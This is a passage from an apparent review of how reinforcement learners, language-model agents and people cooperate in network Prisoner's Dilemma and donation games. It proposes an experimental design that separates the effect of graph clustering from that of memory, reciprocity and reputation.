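The *learning rate* α sets how much weight the latest experience gets relative to earlier ones. The *discount factor* γ sets how much future payoffs count, much as the continuation probability w does. If α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, the old value is 10, the payoff is 2 and the best value in the new state is 12, then the new value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (2 + 10.8) = 10.28. *Deep* Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network.

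A learner whose state is only its own last action illustrates the effect of the state. Against a tit-for-tat partner with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, its Q-values settle as follows.

| Learner's last action | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 20 | 18.3 |
| Defected | 17 | 15.3 |

Cooperating is better in both rows, so the learner always cooperates. Against a partner that ignores its actions, cooperating would be worse by 1, the cost c, in both rows. This agent can learn to cooperate with a reciprocator, but it cannot reciprocate, because its state does not include its partner's actions. If every agent on a graph has this state, none can reciprocate, so none has a reciprocator to learn to cooperate with.

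### Five kinds of state

A *policy* assigns an action to each state. The table lists five kinds of state and the number of deterministic policies each allows an agent with four neighbours.

| State | Possible policies | What the policy can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | nothing |
| Own last action | 4 | the agent's own behaviour |
| Number of neighbours who cooperated | 32 | the neighbourhood as a whole |
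| Current partner's last action | 4 | what this partner did |
| Current partner's identity | 16 | who this partner is |

Cimini and Sánchez's aspiration-based learners, from the previous section, belong in the first row.

Only the last three kinds let an agent respond to others. With identity alone, the response is limited: the learner can cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another, but it has to relearn its values when a neighbour changes. Adding the partner's last action allows 256 policies, including tit-for-tat towards each neighbour separately.

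Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, write that early studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma often let agents see only their own previous action, and that most studies of public goods games still do. They describe how much this matters in another game where agents repeatedly choose between two options and those in the minority win. Early learners knew only their own past choices, and the number choosing each option fluctuated widely. Q-learners could coordinate optimally when their state was the number of agents who had chosen a given option in the previous round.

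### Lattices where agents see only themselves

In three recent lattice studies, each learner sees only its own last action. It has at most four neighbours and takes the same action towards all of them. All three studies use the *weak* Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation yields 1, defecting against a cooperator yields T (between 1 and 2), and every other outcome yields 0. Cooperating and defecting yield the same payoff against a defector, so the dilemma is milder than in the donation game.

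In *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning*, Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein (2025) found little cooperation on a full 100 × 100 lattice. Some cooperation survived even when T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, was high, whereas at high T it disappears if players copy their neighbours by a fixed rule. The researchers attribute this to players learning that nobody earns anything if everyone defects.

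A simpler mechanism may be enough. A defector among defectors earns 0, and at the study's learning rate of 0.75 and discount factor of 0.8, the value of defecting then shrinks by 15 per cent with each update. The value of cooperating stays where it was when the agent last tried it. Once the value of defecting falls below that, the agent switches back to cooperation. The Q-values partly reflect what the neighbours did, since payoffs depend on it, and at such a high learning rate the latest payoff dominates. The agent therefore has a crude memory of its combined payoff from all its neighbours.

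Removing players from the lattice raised cooperation, partly because the cooperation rate included players with no neighbours. When players occupy a tenth of the sites, about two thirds of them have no neighbours. They earn 0 whatever they do and choose at random, so about half their moves count as cooperation without helping anyone. In another version, agents could choose to copy their best-earning neighbour, which gave them the copying that network reciprocity needs. Those that did tended to form cooperative clusters, although cooperation still died out under most conditions.

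In *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent's reward is a weighted average of its payoff and its reputation. Reputation ranges from 0 to 100, rising by one point when the agent cooperates and falling by one when it defects. With no weight on reputation, cooperation was low even at T = 1.05, where defecting against a cooperating neighbour earns only 5 per cent more than cooperating. By the general version of the b/c > k rule, that game is equivalent to one with b/c = 41, ten times the degree, so cooperators should do well if agents copied their neighbours.

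Cooperation rose with the weight on reputation, and Du and colleagues conclude that reputation strengthens network reciprocity. Cooperators formed clusters, though less compact ones than under imitation. But agents can't see their neighbours' reputations, so they can't reward a good one. The extra reward goes directly to the agent that cooperates. At full weight the payoffs no longer count, so there is no dilemma.

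In the third study, *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent explores more when its reputation is below its neighbours' average and less when it is above. With a baseline exploration rate of 1 per cent and the strongest setting, an agent half the scale below its neighbours would act at random in about 8 per cent of rounds, and one half the scale above in about 0.1 per cent. Combined with a reward for the agent's own reputation, adaptive exploration raised cooperation, and at intermediate weights it produced a stable checkerboard of cooperators and defectors. An agent still cannot withhold help from a neighbour with a bad record, because that record changes only how often the agent explores.

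### Counting cooperative neighbours

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, asked how much information learners need. Agents on a 50 × 50 lattice played a donation game with b = 1.1 and c = 0.1 (b/c = 11). Each agent's state was how many of its k neighbours had cooperated in the last round, with k varied from 1 to 12, and it took the same action towards all of them.

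The learners became conditional cooperators without being programmed to. As the share of cooperating neighbours rose, more agents had a higher Q-value for cooperating than for defecting. Cooperation was highest, though still modest, with about three neighbours. With one neighbour, agents defected except when exploring. With three, they typically cooperated for about 6 rounds and then defected for about 15. With twelve, they cooperated for one round at a time and switched often. On scale-free networks, cooperation peaked among nodes with four neighbours, and hubs hardly cooperated. By contrast, hubs are usually the most dependable cooperators when players copy their neighbours.

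Clusters of cooperators do not seem to cause the peak at moderate k. Ku and colleagues saw no obvious spatial patterns, and a calculation that leaves out agents' positions also produced the peak. That calculation takes the agents' preferences from the simulations, so it does not explain how those preferences arise. Cooperation was negligible at every k when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower, as would be expected if cooperating brought a later reward, which it does under reciprocity. Zheng and colleagues report the same pattern in pairs of Q-learners, which cooperate most when they learn slowly and value the future highly.

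Ku and colleagues attribute the peak to agents having too little information when they have too few neighbours, and being unable to learn what to do in each state when they have too many. An agent with three neighbours has 8 Q-values to learn, while one with twelve has 26, many of them for states with several cooperating neighbours that almost never occur. In support of this explanation, a higher learning rate raised cooperation when agents had many neighbours and lowered it when they had few.

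But changing k also changes the incentives. The section on human experiments gave the condition b/c > k/m, where m measures how strongly neighbours respond. By this condition, the next round's return covers the cost of cooperating only if m exceeds k/11. This minimum is about 0.3 with three neighbours but above 1 with twelve, and m cannot exceed 1. Counting returns from later rounds lowers the minimum somewhat. Cooperation on the lattice could therefore decline with k even if agents learned perfectly.

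This does not explain why hubs defect. Most of a hub's neighbours have few neighbours themselves, so the hub's action makes up a large part of what they see, and cooperating should bring the hub a good return. The difficulty of learning in a table with many states is a better explanation for the hubs' defection.

One-way links may also contribute to the low cooperation at k = 1 and k = 2 on the lattice. As Ku and colleagues describe the procedure, each player draws its own neighbours from the four nearest, so a link need not run both ways. With k = 1, the player that determines an agent's payoff observes that agent's cooperation only a quarter of the time, compared with three quarters of the time with k = 3. This can be only part of the explanation, because cooperation also rose up to degree 4 on the scale-free networks, where links do run both ways.

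*Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same state, the number of cooperators among an agent and its four neighbours, but the reward combines the agent's own average payoff with its neighbours' average payoff. The weight on the neighbours' payoff is their average reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when they cooperate.

Cooperating lowers an agent's own average payoff by c and raises its neighbours' average by b/4. Its reward therefore rises immediately if rb/4 > (1 − r)c, which gives

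b/c > 4(1 − r)/r.

In the simulations, the whole population could reach full cooperation if b/c was about 3.4 or more, with abrupt shifts between cooperation and defection at slightly lower ratios. At 3.4, an agent gains from cooperating once its neighbours' average reputation exceeds 0.54, even if none of them ever responds. Agents start with an average reputation of 0.5, so many neighbourhoods begin close to this threshold. Clusters of cooperators form, and they spread because a cooperative neighbourhood makes cooperation rewarding for everyone inside it. Each agent's reward includes what its neighbours earn, so the simulations provide little evidence about reciprocity between learners with purely selfish rewards.

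### One remembered action

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) provide the most direct evidence on learners that remember a single opponent's action, in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*. They placed 32 deep Q-learners on a graph. In each round, every agent met a randomly chosen neighbour, saw that opponent's last action, and cooperated or defected. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b/c = 5, shifted and rescaled without changing the incentives. The discount factor was 0.99, and 5 per cent of actions were exploratory.

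An agent with this state has four possible policies. It can always cooperate, always defect, match the opponent's last action, or do the opposite. Son and colleagues ran 100,000 rounds on 100 graphs of each of three types:

- In an *Erdős–Rényi* graph, every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. The researchers drew this chance from between 0.1 and 1.
- A *Watts–Strogatz* graph begins as a ring where everyone has four neighbours, and then some links move to random nodes. The average degree stays at 4, but shortcuts appear.
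- A *Barabási–Albert* graph grows node by node, and new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones. Each new node added between one and four links.

They measured the share of meetings in the last 100 rounds in which both agents defected.

| Graph type | Less mutual defection | More mutual defection |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | low chance of a link | chance of a link above 0.2: most runs ended in complete mutual defection |
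| Watts–Strogatz | average path longer than 3.5: below 60% | average path shorter than 3: above 90% in some runs |
| Barabási–Albert | average path longer than 3: at most 60% | three or four links per new node: many runs above 80% |

Sparser graphs and graphs with longer paths therefore had less mutual defection. This doesn't mean cooperation was high, since agents choosing at random would both defect in only 25 per cent of meetings.

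Son and colleagues attribute the effect of density to how often an agent's opponents change. An agent with many neighbours is more likely to meet different strategies in succession, which they compare to having a lower discount factor. With their payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player stops being worthwhile when the discount factor falls to 0.2, the value of c/b in the condition w > c/b. But by the earlier formula for repeat meetings, a discount factor of 0.99 gives the next meeting with the same neighbour a weight of 0.94 with six neighbours and 0.76 with thirty-one. Rarer repeat meetings therefore cannot by themselves explain why cooperation collapsed at a degree of about six. A likelier cause is that agents learn while their neighbours are also changing, and an agent with many neighbours gets more mixed evidence about the payoff from cooperating.

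Cooperation collapsed at an average degree close to b/c, which was 5. A link probability of 0.2 gives an average degree of 6.2, and three links per new node give about 5.4. This resembles the b/c > k rule, although these agents never copy anyone. The Watts–Strogatz graphs are evidence against this reading, because their average degree is always 4, below b/c, yet mutual defection became common after heavy rewiring. Son and colleagues tested only one ratio, so their results cannot show whether the point of collapse changes with b/c.

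For the Watts–Strogatz graphs, they suggest that defection spreads faster when paths are short. Rewiring also makes degrees unequal and lowers the chance that two neighbours of the same agent are themselves neighbours, from half on the original ring to about 13 per cent after complete rewiring. Any of these changes could have weakened cooperation.

### Memory of a partner or a reputation

The kind of reciprocity these agents could learn depends on whom the remembered action was aimed at. Copying what the opponent last did to the agent itself is tit-for-tat, while copying what the opponent last did to anyone is indirect reciprocity.

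Son and colleagues do not state this outright, but their account suggests the second reading. They define the state as the assigned opponent's previous actions, without restricting it to earlier meetings with the same agent. In a version with partner selection, agents inspect the records of all 31 others before choosing whom to play. Son and colleagues also note that agents who retaliate have more defections in their own records, which are visible to third parties, so exploiters can recognise and avoid them.

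On this reading, an agent's next opponent responds to its last action whether or not the two have met before. The degree then has no effect on how quickly other agents respond to a defection, so the repeat-meeting argument does not apply. Retaliation can also spread, which does not happen with ordinary tit-for-tat. An agent that defects against a defector looks like a defector to its next opponent, who may defect in turn, so a single defection can lead to defections between agents who never met the original defector. Something similar happens when each agent plays a single action against all its neighbours, although here each agent chooses separately for each opponent.

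So the agents in the largest set of graph simulations that include remembered actions were probably not using direct reciprocity. Son and colleagues also did not run the same graphs with agents that remember nothing, so the results do not show how much the remembered action contributed.

### Knowing who the partner is

In the partner-selection experiments, Son and colleagues also tested the effect of showing agents each other's identities. All of these experiments used complete graphs, so any of the 32 agents could pick any other. Each agent had a second neural network for choosing partners, and both networks received the candidates' last 1, 5 or 10 actions. In half the settings, both networks also received each candidate's identity as a string of five binary digits. Each setting was run 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

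Without identities, mutual cooperation became common, and its final level did not differ significantly with the number of remembered actions. With identities and one remembered action, mutual cooperation rose to about 40 per cent early on, then fell below 30 per cent by the end. With identities and 5 or 10 remembered actions, it ended above 50 per cent and was no longer clearly different from the settings without identities.

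Son and colleagues argue that knowing other agents' identities helps exploiters more than it helps their victims. Other agents rarely choose a defector as a partner, so a defector mostly plays the one agent it has picked, and needs to learn only that defecting against this agent is rewarded. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. Without identities, it could learn one general rule for anyone with a bad record.

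The result may not carry over to sparse graphs. With one remembered action, adding partners' identities raises the number of possible states from 2 to 62 on the complete graph, but only to 8 for an agent with four neighbours. If a victim starts to retaliate, an agent with four neighbours cannot switch to exploiting any of the 27 agents it is not connected to. Identities also did not give the agents in the study a memory of their own dealings. If the record covers actions towards anyone, an agent knows who its partner is and what that partner last did to somebody, but not what the partner last did to the agent itself.

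Learning algorithms can find good reciprocal strategies when the state includes a pair's history. Zheng and colleagues describe a study in which multi-agent reinforcement learning discovered "memory-two bilateral reciprocity", a strategy that outperformed most known strategies in pairwise play and came to dominate evolving populations.

### Language models as players

Language-model agents do not learn during the games in these studies. Before each move, software sends the model a *prompt*, a text that describes the game and some of what has happened, and the model replies with an action. The prompt therefore serves as the state, and the model can respond only to events the prompt includes.

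Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the Spanish high-school experiment with language models in place of the students. Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, put 50 agents with assigned personalities on fixed graphs. In Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, eight agents played for 16 rounds and could add or drop links after each round.

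| | History in the prompt | Action | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | neighbours' choices and payoffs in the last round | one for all neighbours | fixed, or rewired every round |
| Qiu | earlier rounds with this neighbour, plus a summary of the neighbourhood's last actions | one for each neighbour | fixed |
| Fardnia and colleagues | neighbours' last actions, plus the agent's own budget | one for all neighbours | chosen partly by the agents |

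Only Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared models with people in the same game. They tested nine open-weight models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, a modified version of each, Llama 4, two DeepSeek models, Qwen3 and SmolLM2. In the prompt, they called the two actions GREEN and BROWN to make the game harder to recognise. The models' cooperation levels differed widely on the same lattice, and Llama 4 came closest to the average of the human players, who were students. Developers have since released successors to these models, including Meta's Muse Spark.

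Like the students, Llama 4 agents cooperated more at first and then settled at a lower level, which was similar on the lattice and the heterogeneous network. The students' moody conditional cooperation followed roughly straight lines, whereas the agents' response to their neighbours was often steeper and not linear. On the lattice, the agents' slope after defection was the reverse of the students', and their chance of cooperating again after cooperating typically differed from the students' by about 0.4. Repeating the simulation 20 times gave nearly the same curves, so chance does not explain the mismatch.

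Keeping neighbours fixed also had inconsistent effects. The students cooperated about 8 percentage points more with fixed than with changing neighbours on both networks. Llama 4 cooperated more with fixed neighbours on the lattice (29 against 24 per cent) but less on the heterogeneous network (31 against 36 per cent). With one round of history and a single action towards all neighbours, the agents seem to have gained no reliable advantage from meeting the same neighbours again. The prompt also gave the neighbours' payoffs, so a model could have copied its most successful neighbour, but the analysis of decision rules relates choices only to neighbours' actions.

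Qiu's agents could see the earlier rounds with each neighbour and treat each one differently, which is all that direct reciprocity needs. The main experiments used Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, a small model from an earlier generation. Cooperation fell with rewiring, as in Son and colleagues' Watts–Strogatz graphs. It was highest on a regular graph of degree 4, slightly lower when a tenth of the links were random, and lower still when half were. Qiu attributes the decline to shortcuts exposing clusters of cooperators to exploitation.

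Probably neither clustering nor reciprocity produced most of this cooperation. The payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, are equivalent to a b/c ratio of 2.33, well below the degree, so unconditional cooperators would not spread by copying. When Qiu had the agents play in pairs, with the same kind of history, agents with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76 per cent of the time and those with "thinking" personalities 22 per cent. Many of the "feeling" agents kept cooperating with partners who exploited them. A history in the prompt makes reciprocity possible, but these agents seem to have followed their assigned personalities more than their partners' behaviour. In a network with hubs, changing the hubs' personalities raised cooperation from 28 to 67 per cent.

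Fardnia and colleagues used Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3, which are also older models by now. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. When all eight agents used Mistral, they always cooperated, whatever the type of starting network. Because no agent defected, these runs don't show whether Mistral would have retaliated. Mistral agents did face defections in mixed groups, which had two agents from each model. On the Watts–Strogatz network, where each agent was linked on average to more than six of the seven others, Phi-3 cooperated only 28 per cent of the time. Mistral still cooperated 94 per cent of the time, which is close to unconditional cooperation.

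The agents' instructions affected cooperation more than the starting network did. In the mixed groups, overall cooperation ranged from 66 to 76 per cent across the three types of starting network. With a neutral prompt, agents cooperated 65 per cent of the time. Telling them to maximise their own wealth raised this to 89 per cent, and telling them to maximise society's wealth raised it to 93 per cent.

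## How to tell the graph's effect from memory's

Most network experiments compare fixed neighbours with neighbours who change every round. Changing neighbours removes both clusters and repeated contact. Fixed partners can also raise cooperation without a graph. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses human data from Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022), whose subjects played 100 rounds with payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1. The subjects cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. A gap of this size in a network experiment could therefore come entirely from repeated contact.

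### Four factors to vary separately

A design that separates the causes needs four factors with two settings each, which gives sixteen combinations, or cells:

- Memory is on or off. With memory on, an agent sees what its current partner last did to it. With memory off, it sees nothing about its partners.
- Partners stay the same or change at random after every round.
- The population forms one connected sparse graph or many isolated groups. On the graph, each agent has k neighbours. In a group of k + 1, everybody plays everybody else, so each agent again has k partners.
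- An agent chooses one action for all its partners or a separate action for each. Models of network reciprocity typically assume the same strategy towards all neighbours, as *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* points out.

The isolated groups are the most useful addition. Their members meet the same k partners as often as agents on the graph do, so direct reciprocity has the same opportunities, but clusters of cooperators cannot grow beyond the group. By Allen and Nowak's exact condition, if agents copy only within a group of k + 1, selection never favours unconditional cooperators, however large the benefit.

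The table gives each explanation's prediction, assuming it is the only one that applies. It includes reputation because agents may respond to how their partners treat others.

| Cell | Clustering, if agents copy | Direct reciprocity, separate actions | Direct reciprocity, one action for all | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory off, fixed partners, graph | cooperation if b/c > k | none | none | none |
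| Memory off, fixed partners, groups | none | none | none | none |
| Memory off, changing partners, graph or groups | none | none | none | none |
| Memory on, fixed partners, graph | cooperation if b/c > k | cooperation at any k | cooperation if k is small, but retaliation can spread across the graph | cooperation if agents see how partners treat others |
| Memory on, fixed partners, groups | none | same as on the graph | cooperation if k is small, and retaliation stays inside the group | cooperation if agents see how partners treat others |
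| Memory on, changing partners, graph or groups | none | none, unless partners happen to meet again | none, unless partners happen to meet again | cooperation if records follow agents to new partners |

With memory off, the difference in cooperation between the graph and the groups measures the effect of clustering. In the groups, the difference between memory on and memory off measures the effect of reciprocity. If memory adds more cooperation on the graph than in the groups, the two mechanisms reinforce each other. If agents with a single action cooperate less on the graph than in the groups, retaliation is probably spreading from neighbour to neighbour.

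Own-reward learners copy nobody, so their entries in the clustering column should all be "none". Any cooperation they show with memory off must come from something else, such as exploration or a low aspiration level, and serves as the baseline for the other cells.

### Payoffs can act as memory

It is hard to remove the effect of memory completely, because an agent's payoff depends on what its neighbours just did. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, Takahiro Ezaki and Naoki Masuda simulated 100 aspiration-based learners on a ring. Each learner saw only its own payoff per neighbour and became more likely to repeat an action that had earned more than 1. With two neighbours, b = 6 and c = 1, a cooperator earns −1, 2 or 5, depending on whether none, one or both of its neighbours cooperate, and a defector earns 0, 3 or 6. A cooperator therefore tends to continue if at least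 one neighbour cooperated and to stop if neither did, which is conditional cooperation even though the agent stores no record of anyone's actions.

Fixed neighbours raised cooperation among these learners when b/c was 6 and k was 2. The advantage shrank as k grew, and it was small at every k when b/c was 2. Cooperators also clustered under the conditions where fixed neighbours helped. Rand and colleagues found the same pattern in people, and among these learners it arose without copying. Cimini and Sánchez found no such effect among similar learners, but they used b/c = 3 and about ten neighbours, and Ezaki and Masuda's results also suggest little effect at those values.

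To exclude memory, an experimenter can hold each agent's strategy constant for a block of rounds and let the agent learn only from its average payoff over the block. The agent then cannot react to others within a block.

### Degree, meetings and the benefit-to-cost ratio

Raising the degree k can also make each pair meet less often, which may by itself lower cooperation. If each agent plays 40 rounds between updates, it plays 10 rounds with each of four neighbours but only 2 with each of twenty.

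To hold meetings constant, every pair of neighbours should play the same number of rounds, for example ten, at every degree. An agent with eight neighbours then plays 80 rounds between updates, and one with four neighbours plays 40. Payoffs should therefore be averaged per round, and learners should train on equal-sized samples of their experience, or the better-connected agents will learn from twice as much data.

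*Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues that direct reciprocity needs a fixed, sparse network, because a player with more neighbours needs more memory and skill. An experimenter can remove this burden from simulated agents by showing them each partner's last action when they choose. If cooperation still falls as the number of neighbours, k, rises, neither forgetting nor how often partners meet can be the reason.

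The values of b/c should lie on both sides of k, because clustering predicts nothing different from defection below it. Suppose that a simulation has 90 agents, degrees of 4 and 8, and b/c ratios of 3, 6 and 12. By Allen and Nowak's formula, the exact thresholds for unconditional cooperators are 4.3 and 9.5. Clustering alone then predicts:

| b/c | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | defection | defection |
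| 6 | cooperation | defection |
| 12 | cooperation | cooperation |

If agents choose a separate action for each neighbor, play ten rounds per pair and have perfect memory, direct reciprocity predicts that tit-for-tat can survive in all six cases. The ratio of 3 is also useful for copying agents at k = 4, because it lies between the 2.3 that Sun and colleagues' formula gives for deterministic reactive-1 rules and the higher threshold without memory.

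Benefit-to-cost ratios just above k are a poor choice in small populations, where the exact threshold is higher than k. With 24 players and four neighbours each, about the size of Rand and colleagues' online sessions, the threshold is 5.5. Their ratio of 6 was only slightly above it, and spontaneous switching would narrow the margin further.

Reciprocity with a single action for all neighbours also needs a higher b/c when k is larger, so a threshold that rises with k can appear without clustering. Varying b/c alone therefore cannot separate the graph's effect from memory's, and the cells with memory off and the isolated groups are still necessary.

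### Measurements on trained agents

Cooperation rates alone don't show what agents are responding to. Three further measurements help, and the experimenter should take them with the agents' learning turned off.

The simplest measure is how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperated (p) and after its partner defected (q). A large gap between p and q indicates reciprocity. For a Q-learner, the experimenter can read the rule from the learned values. Son and colleagues do this by checking which action has the higher value after each of the opponent's two moves, and they label the four results *cooperator*, *retaliator*, *reverser* and *defector*. People's responses also depend on their own last move, so it is worth calculating p and q separately for rounds after the agent cooperated and rounds after it defected.

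The second measurement replaces one neighbour with a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating. A reciprocator that chooses a separate action for each neighbour stops helping the program but keeps helping the others, while one that must choose a single action for all its neighbours stops helping all of them. Switching the program to cooperation later shows whether the agent forgives.

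Suri and Watts ran a version of this test with people. They placed four computer-controlled players in groups of 24 so that nearly every human had exactly one as a neighbour. These players contributed either everything or nothing in every round. Full contributors raised the humans' contributions and non-contributors lowered them, so people were responding to their neighbours. The effect was about as large in a random network as in isolated groups of six, so links between a subject's neighbours did not amplify it. The effect also did not spread beyond direct neighbours. In a further experiment with only full contributors, placed in pairs, subjects two steps away contributed slightly less than they did without the computer-controlled players.

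*Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (2021) reports a test of trained reinforcement learners that relied on each other to repair their processing centres. The agents had learned that caring for another agent's centre benefited them only if someone cared for theirs, so they did not help unconditionally.

The third measurement is the share of links that join two cooperators, minus the share expected by chance. If a fraction x of agents cooperates, the expected share is x² on a large graph where every agent has the same degree. If the observed share is e, the excess is e − x². Dividing the excess by x(1 − x) gives the assortment that Rand and colleagues and Ezaki and Masuda report. In small groups, reassigning the recorded actions to random positions many times gives a better estimate of the share expected by chance.

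### Three populations with the same cooperation rate

In this invented example, three large populations occupy graphs where everyone has four neighbours, and 60 per cent of actions in each population are cooperative.

- In the first, 60 per cent of agents always cooperate and 40 per cent always defect. They live in patches, so 80 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate.
- In the second, every agent treats each neighbour separately, cooperating with probability 0.8 after that neighbour cooperated and 0.3 after it defected. Cooperation settles where x = 0.8x + 0.3(1 − x), which gives x = 0.6.
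- In the third, every agent cooperates at random 60 per cent of the time, whatever its neighbours do.

| Measurement | Patches of unconditional agents | Reciprocators | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cooperation after the partner cooperated, all records pooled | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Cooperation after the partner defected, all records pooled | 30% | 30% | 60% |
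| Links where both agents cooperate (36% by chance) | 48% | 36% | 36% |
| Cooperation towards a programmed defector | 60% | 30% | 60% |

The first two populations have identical values of p and q when the researcher pools the records of all agents. In the patches, this happens because cooperators live next to cooperators, not because agents respond to each other. The researcher can tell the two populations apart by using the programmed defector or by calculating p and q separately for each agent. The links also show the difference, since reciprocators who respond with some randomness need not cooperate at the same time.

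Agents and people have also cooperated at similar average rates while behaving differently. On the lattice, the Llama 4 agents that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tested cooperated 29 per cent of the time on average, fairly close to the students' 37 per cent. But the students varied much more, with a standard deviation in individual cooperation rates of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the agents. When a fifth of the agents chose at random, some features of the cooperation curve came closer to the human one, but the decision rules still did not match.

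High cooperation with a fixed partner may likewise not come from reciprocity. In Gao and Raffo's small study of language models playing in pairs, Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round whether its partner stayed the same or changed. Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one (28 per cent), the opposite of the human pattern. The models saw past rounds only in the fixed condition, so the study cannot separate the effect of memory from the effect of changing partners. Cooperation with a new partner is a useful extra measurement for such agents. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) records it separately in tournaments with repeated play, competition between groups, or both.

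### Reputation as a third explanation

Fixed neighbours may also cooperate because they watch how their neighbours treat one another. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, show that limits on memory can determine whether direct reciprocity or reputation takes over. They simulated 240 agents on random networks, linking each pair with probability 0.1, which gave agents an average of about 24 neighbours. The payoffs were equivalent to a b/c of 2.33, far below the average degree. Agents chose a separate action for each neighbour and occasionally copied the strategy of the neighbour with the highest average payoff.

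Tit-for-tat and the unconditional strategies competed with several reputation rules. *Connected Reciprocity* copies what the partner last did to a neighbour the two players share. *Unconnected Reciprocity* copies what the partner last did to any of the partner's neighbours.

Tit-for-tat players with perfect memory took over in almost every simulation, even from a small initial share. Righi and Takács then made them forget some partners' last actions and fall back on a default. Tit-for-tat lost its dominance to Connected Reciprocity as soon as recall was imperfect, and these runs ended either in complete defection or with about half of all actions cooperative. Connected Reciprocity outperformed Unconnected Reciprocity because its information came from agents that both partners play, so a defection had consequences for all three within a step or two. Defectors easily exploited players who relied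 on reports from agents they never met.

An experimenter who weakens memory to weaken reciprocity may find that some cooperation remains because agents use reputation, and wrongly credit the graph. In simulations, the safest precaution is to show agents only what their partners did to them. A direct test for reputation is to pair an agent with a programmed partner that cooperates with it but defects against a neighbour they share. An agent that plays tit-for-tat keeps cooperating with this partner, while one that uses reputation stops.

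This test requires agents to choose a separate action for each partner. If each agent uses a single action for everyone, a partner's last move towards the agent is also its last move towards everybody else, so direct reciprocity and reputation use the same information on a fixed graph. Reshuffling partners can then help distinguish the two, because reputation still works among strangers if they can see each other's records.

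A graph and isolated groups also differ in how much agents can learn from shared neighbours. In Suri and Watts' isolated groups, all of a subject's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, while in their random network only about 9 per cent of pairs of a subject's neighbours were. If agents can see what happens between their neighbours, Connected Reciprocity gives the groups an advantage that does not come from direct reciprocity.

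### Which cells researchers have tested

The closest existing run of this design is in *The Role of Social Structure in the Maintenance of Cooperative Regimes* (Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod, 2001). They simulated 256 agents with reactive-1 strategies, each playing four-move games with four chosen partners in every period. After each period, agents copied the best-scoring agent they had met, with frequent errors. Payoffs ranged from 1 per move for mutual defection to 3 for mutual cooperation.

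| Partners | Average payoff per move | Share of time that high cooperation lasted, once reached |
|---|---|---|
| New random partners every period | 1.09 | 1.5% |
| Fixed, on a square lattice | 2.56 | 99.7% |
| Fixed, on a random network | 2.58 | 99.5% |
| Fixed random network, 10% of partners replaced each period | 2.39 | 84% |
| Fixed random network, 30% replaced | 2.10 | 40% |
| Fixed random network, 50% replaced | 1.26 | 6% |

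The fixed random network sustained cooperation as well as the lattice, so cooperation did not depend on neighbours sharing other neighbours. Axelrod, Riolo and Cohen (2002), in *Beyond Geography*, tracked the average p and q in the same model. Populations with fixed partners settled near tit-for-tat (high p and low q), while those with new partners stayed close to constant defection.

Reshuffling has a different effect here than in human experiments. Partners changed only between games, so agents could always reciprocate within a game, and they carried no memory of a partner into the next game even when partners were fixed. Fixed partners mattered because agents played again with those they had copied, which made cooperative strategies more likely to meet each other. The fall from about 2.6 to 1.1 when partners were reshuffled therefore measures what clustering adds for agents that can already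 reciprocate. Because this result depends on copying, it would not carry over to agents that learn from their own rewards. The simulations have no condition without memory, and their b/c equivalent of 2.33 is below k.

Other studies cover different parts of the design.

| Study | Memory | Partners | Structure | Action | b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, simulated copiers | on | fixed and changing | graph | separate | below k |
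| Ezaki and Masuda, own-reward learners | payoff only | fixed and changing | graph | one for all | both sides of k |
| Son and colleagues, deep Q-learners | on | fixed | graph | separate | both sides of k, by varying k |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, language models | on | fixed and changing | graph | one for all | above k |
| Rand and colleagues, people | on | fixed and changing | graph | one for all | both sides of k |
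| Suri and Watts, people | on | fixed | graph and groups | one for all | below k |

Son and colleagues varied how many past actions their agents saw when choosing partners, but none of these studies compares agents with and without memory, or agents that take one action toward all their neighbors with agents that choose a separate action for each. Theorists have switched memory off, for instance by setting the continuation probability to zero in Ohtsuki and Nowak's model, but no one seems to have tested learning agents with and without memory on the same graph, or learning agents in isolated groups with the same number of partners.

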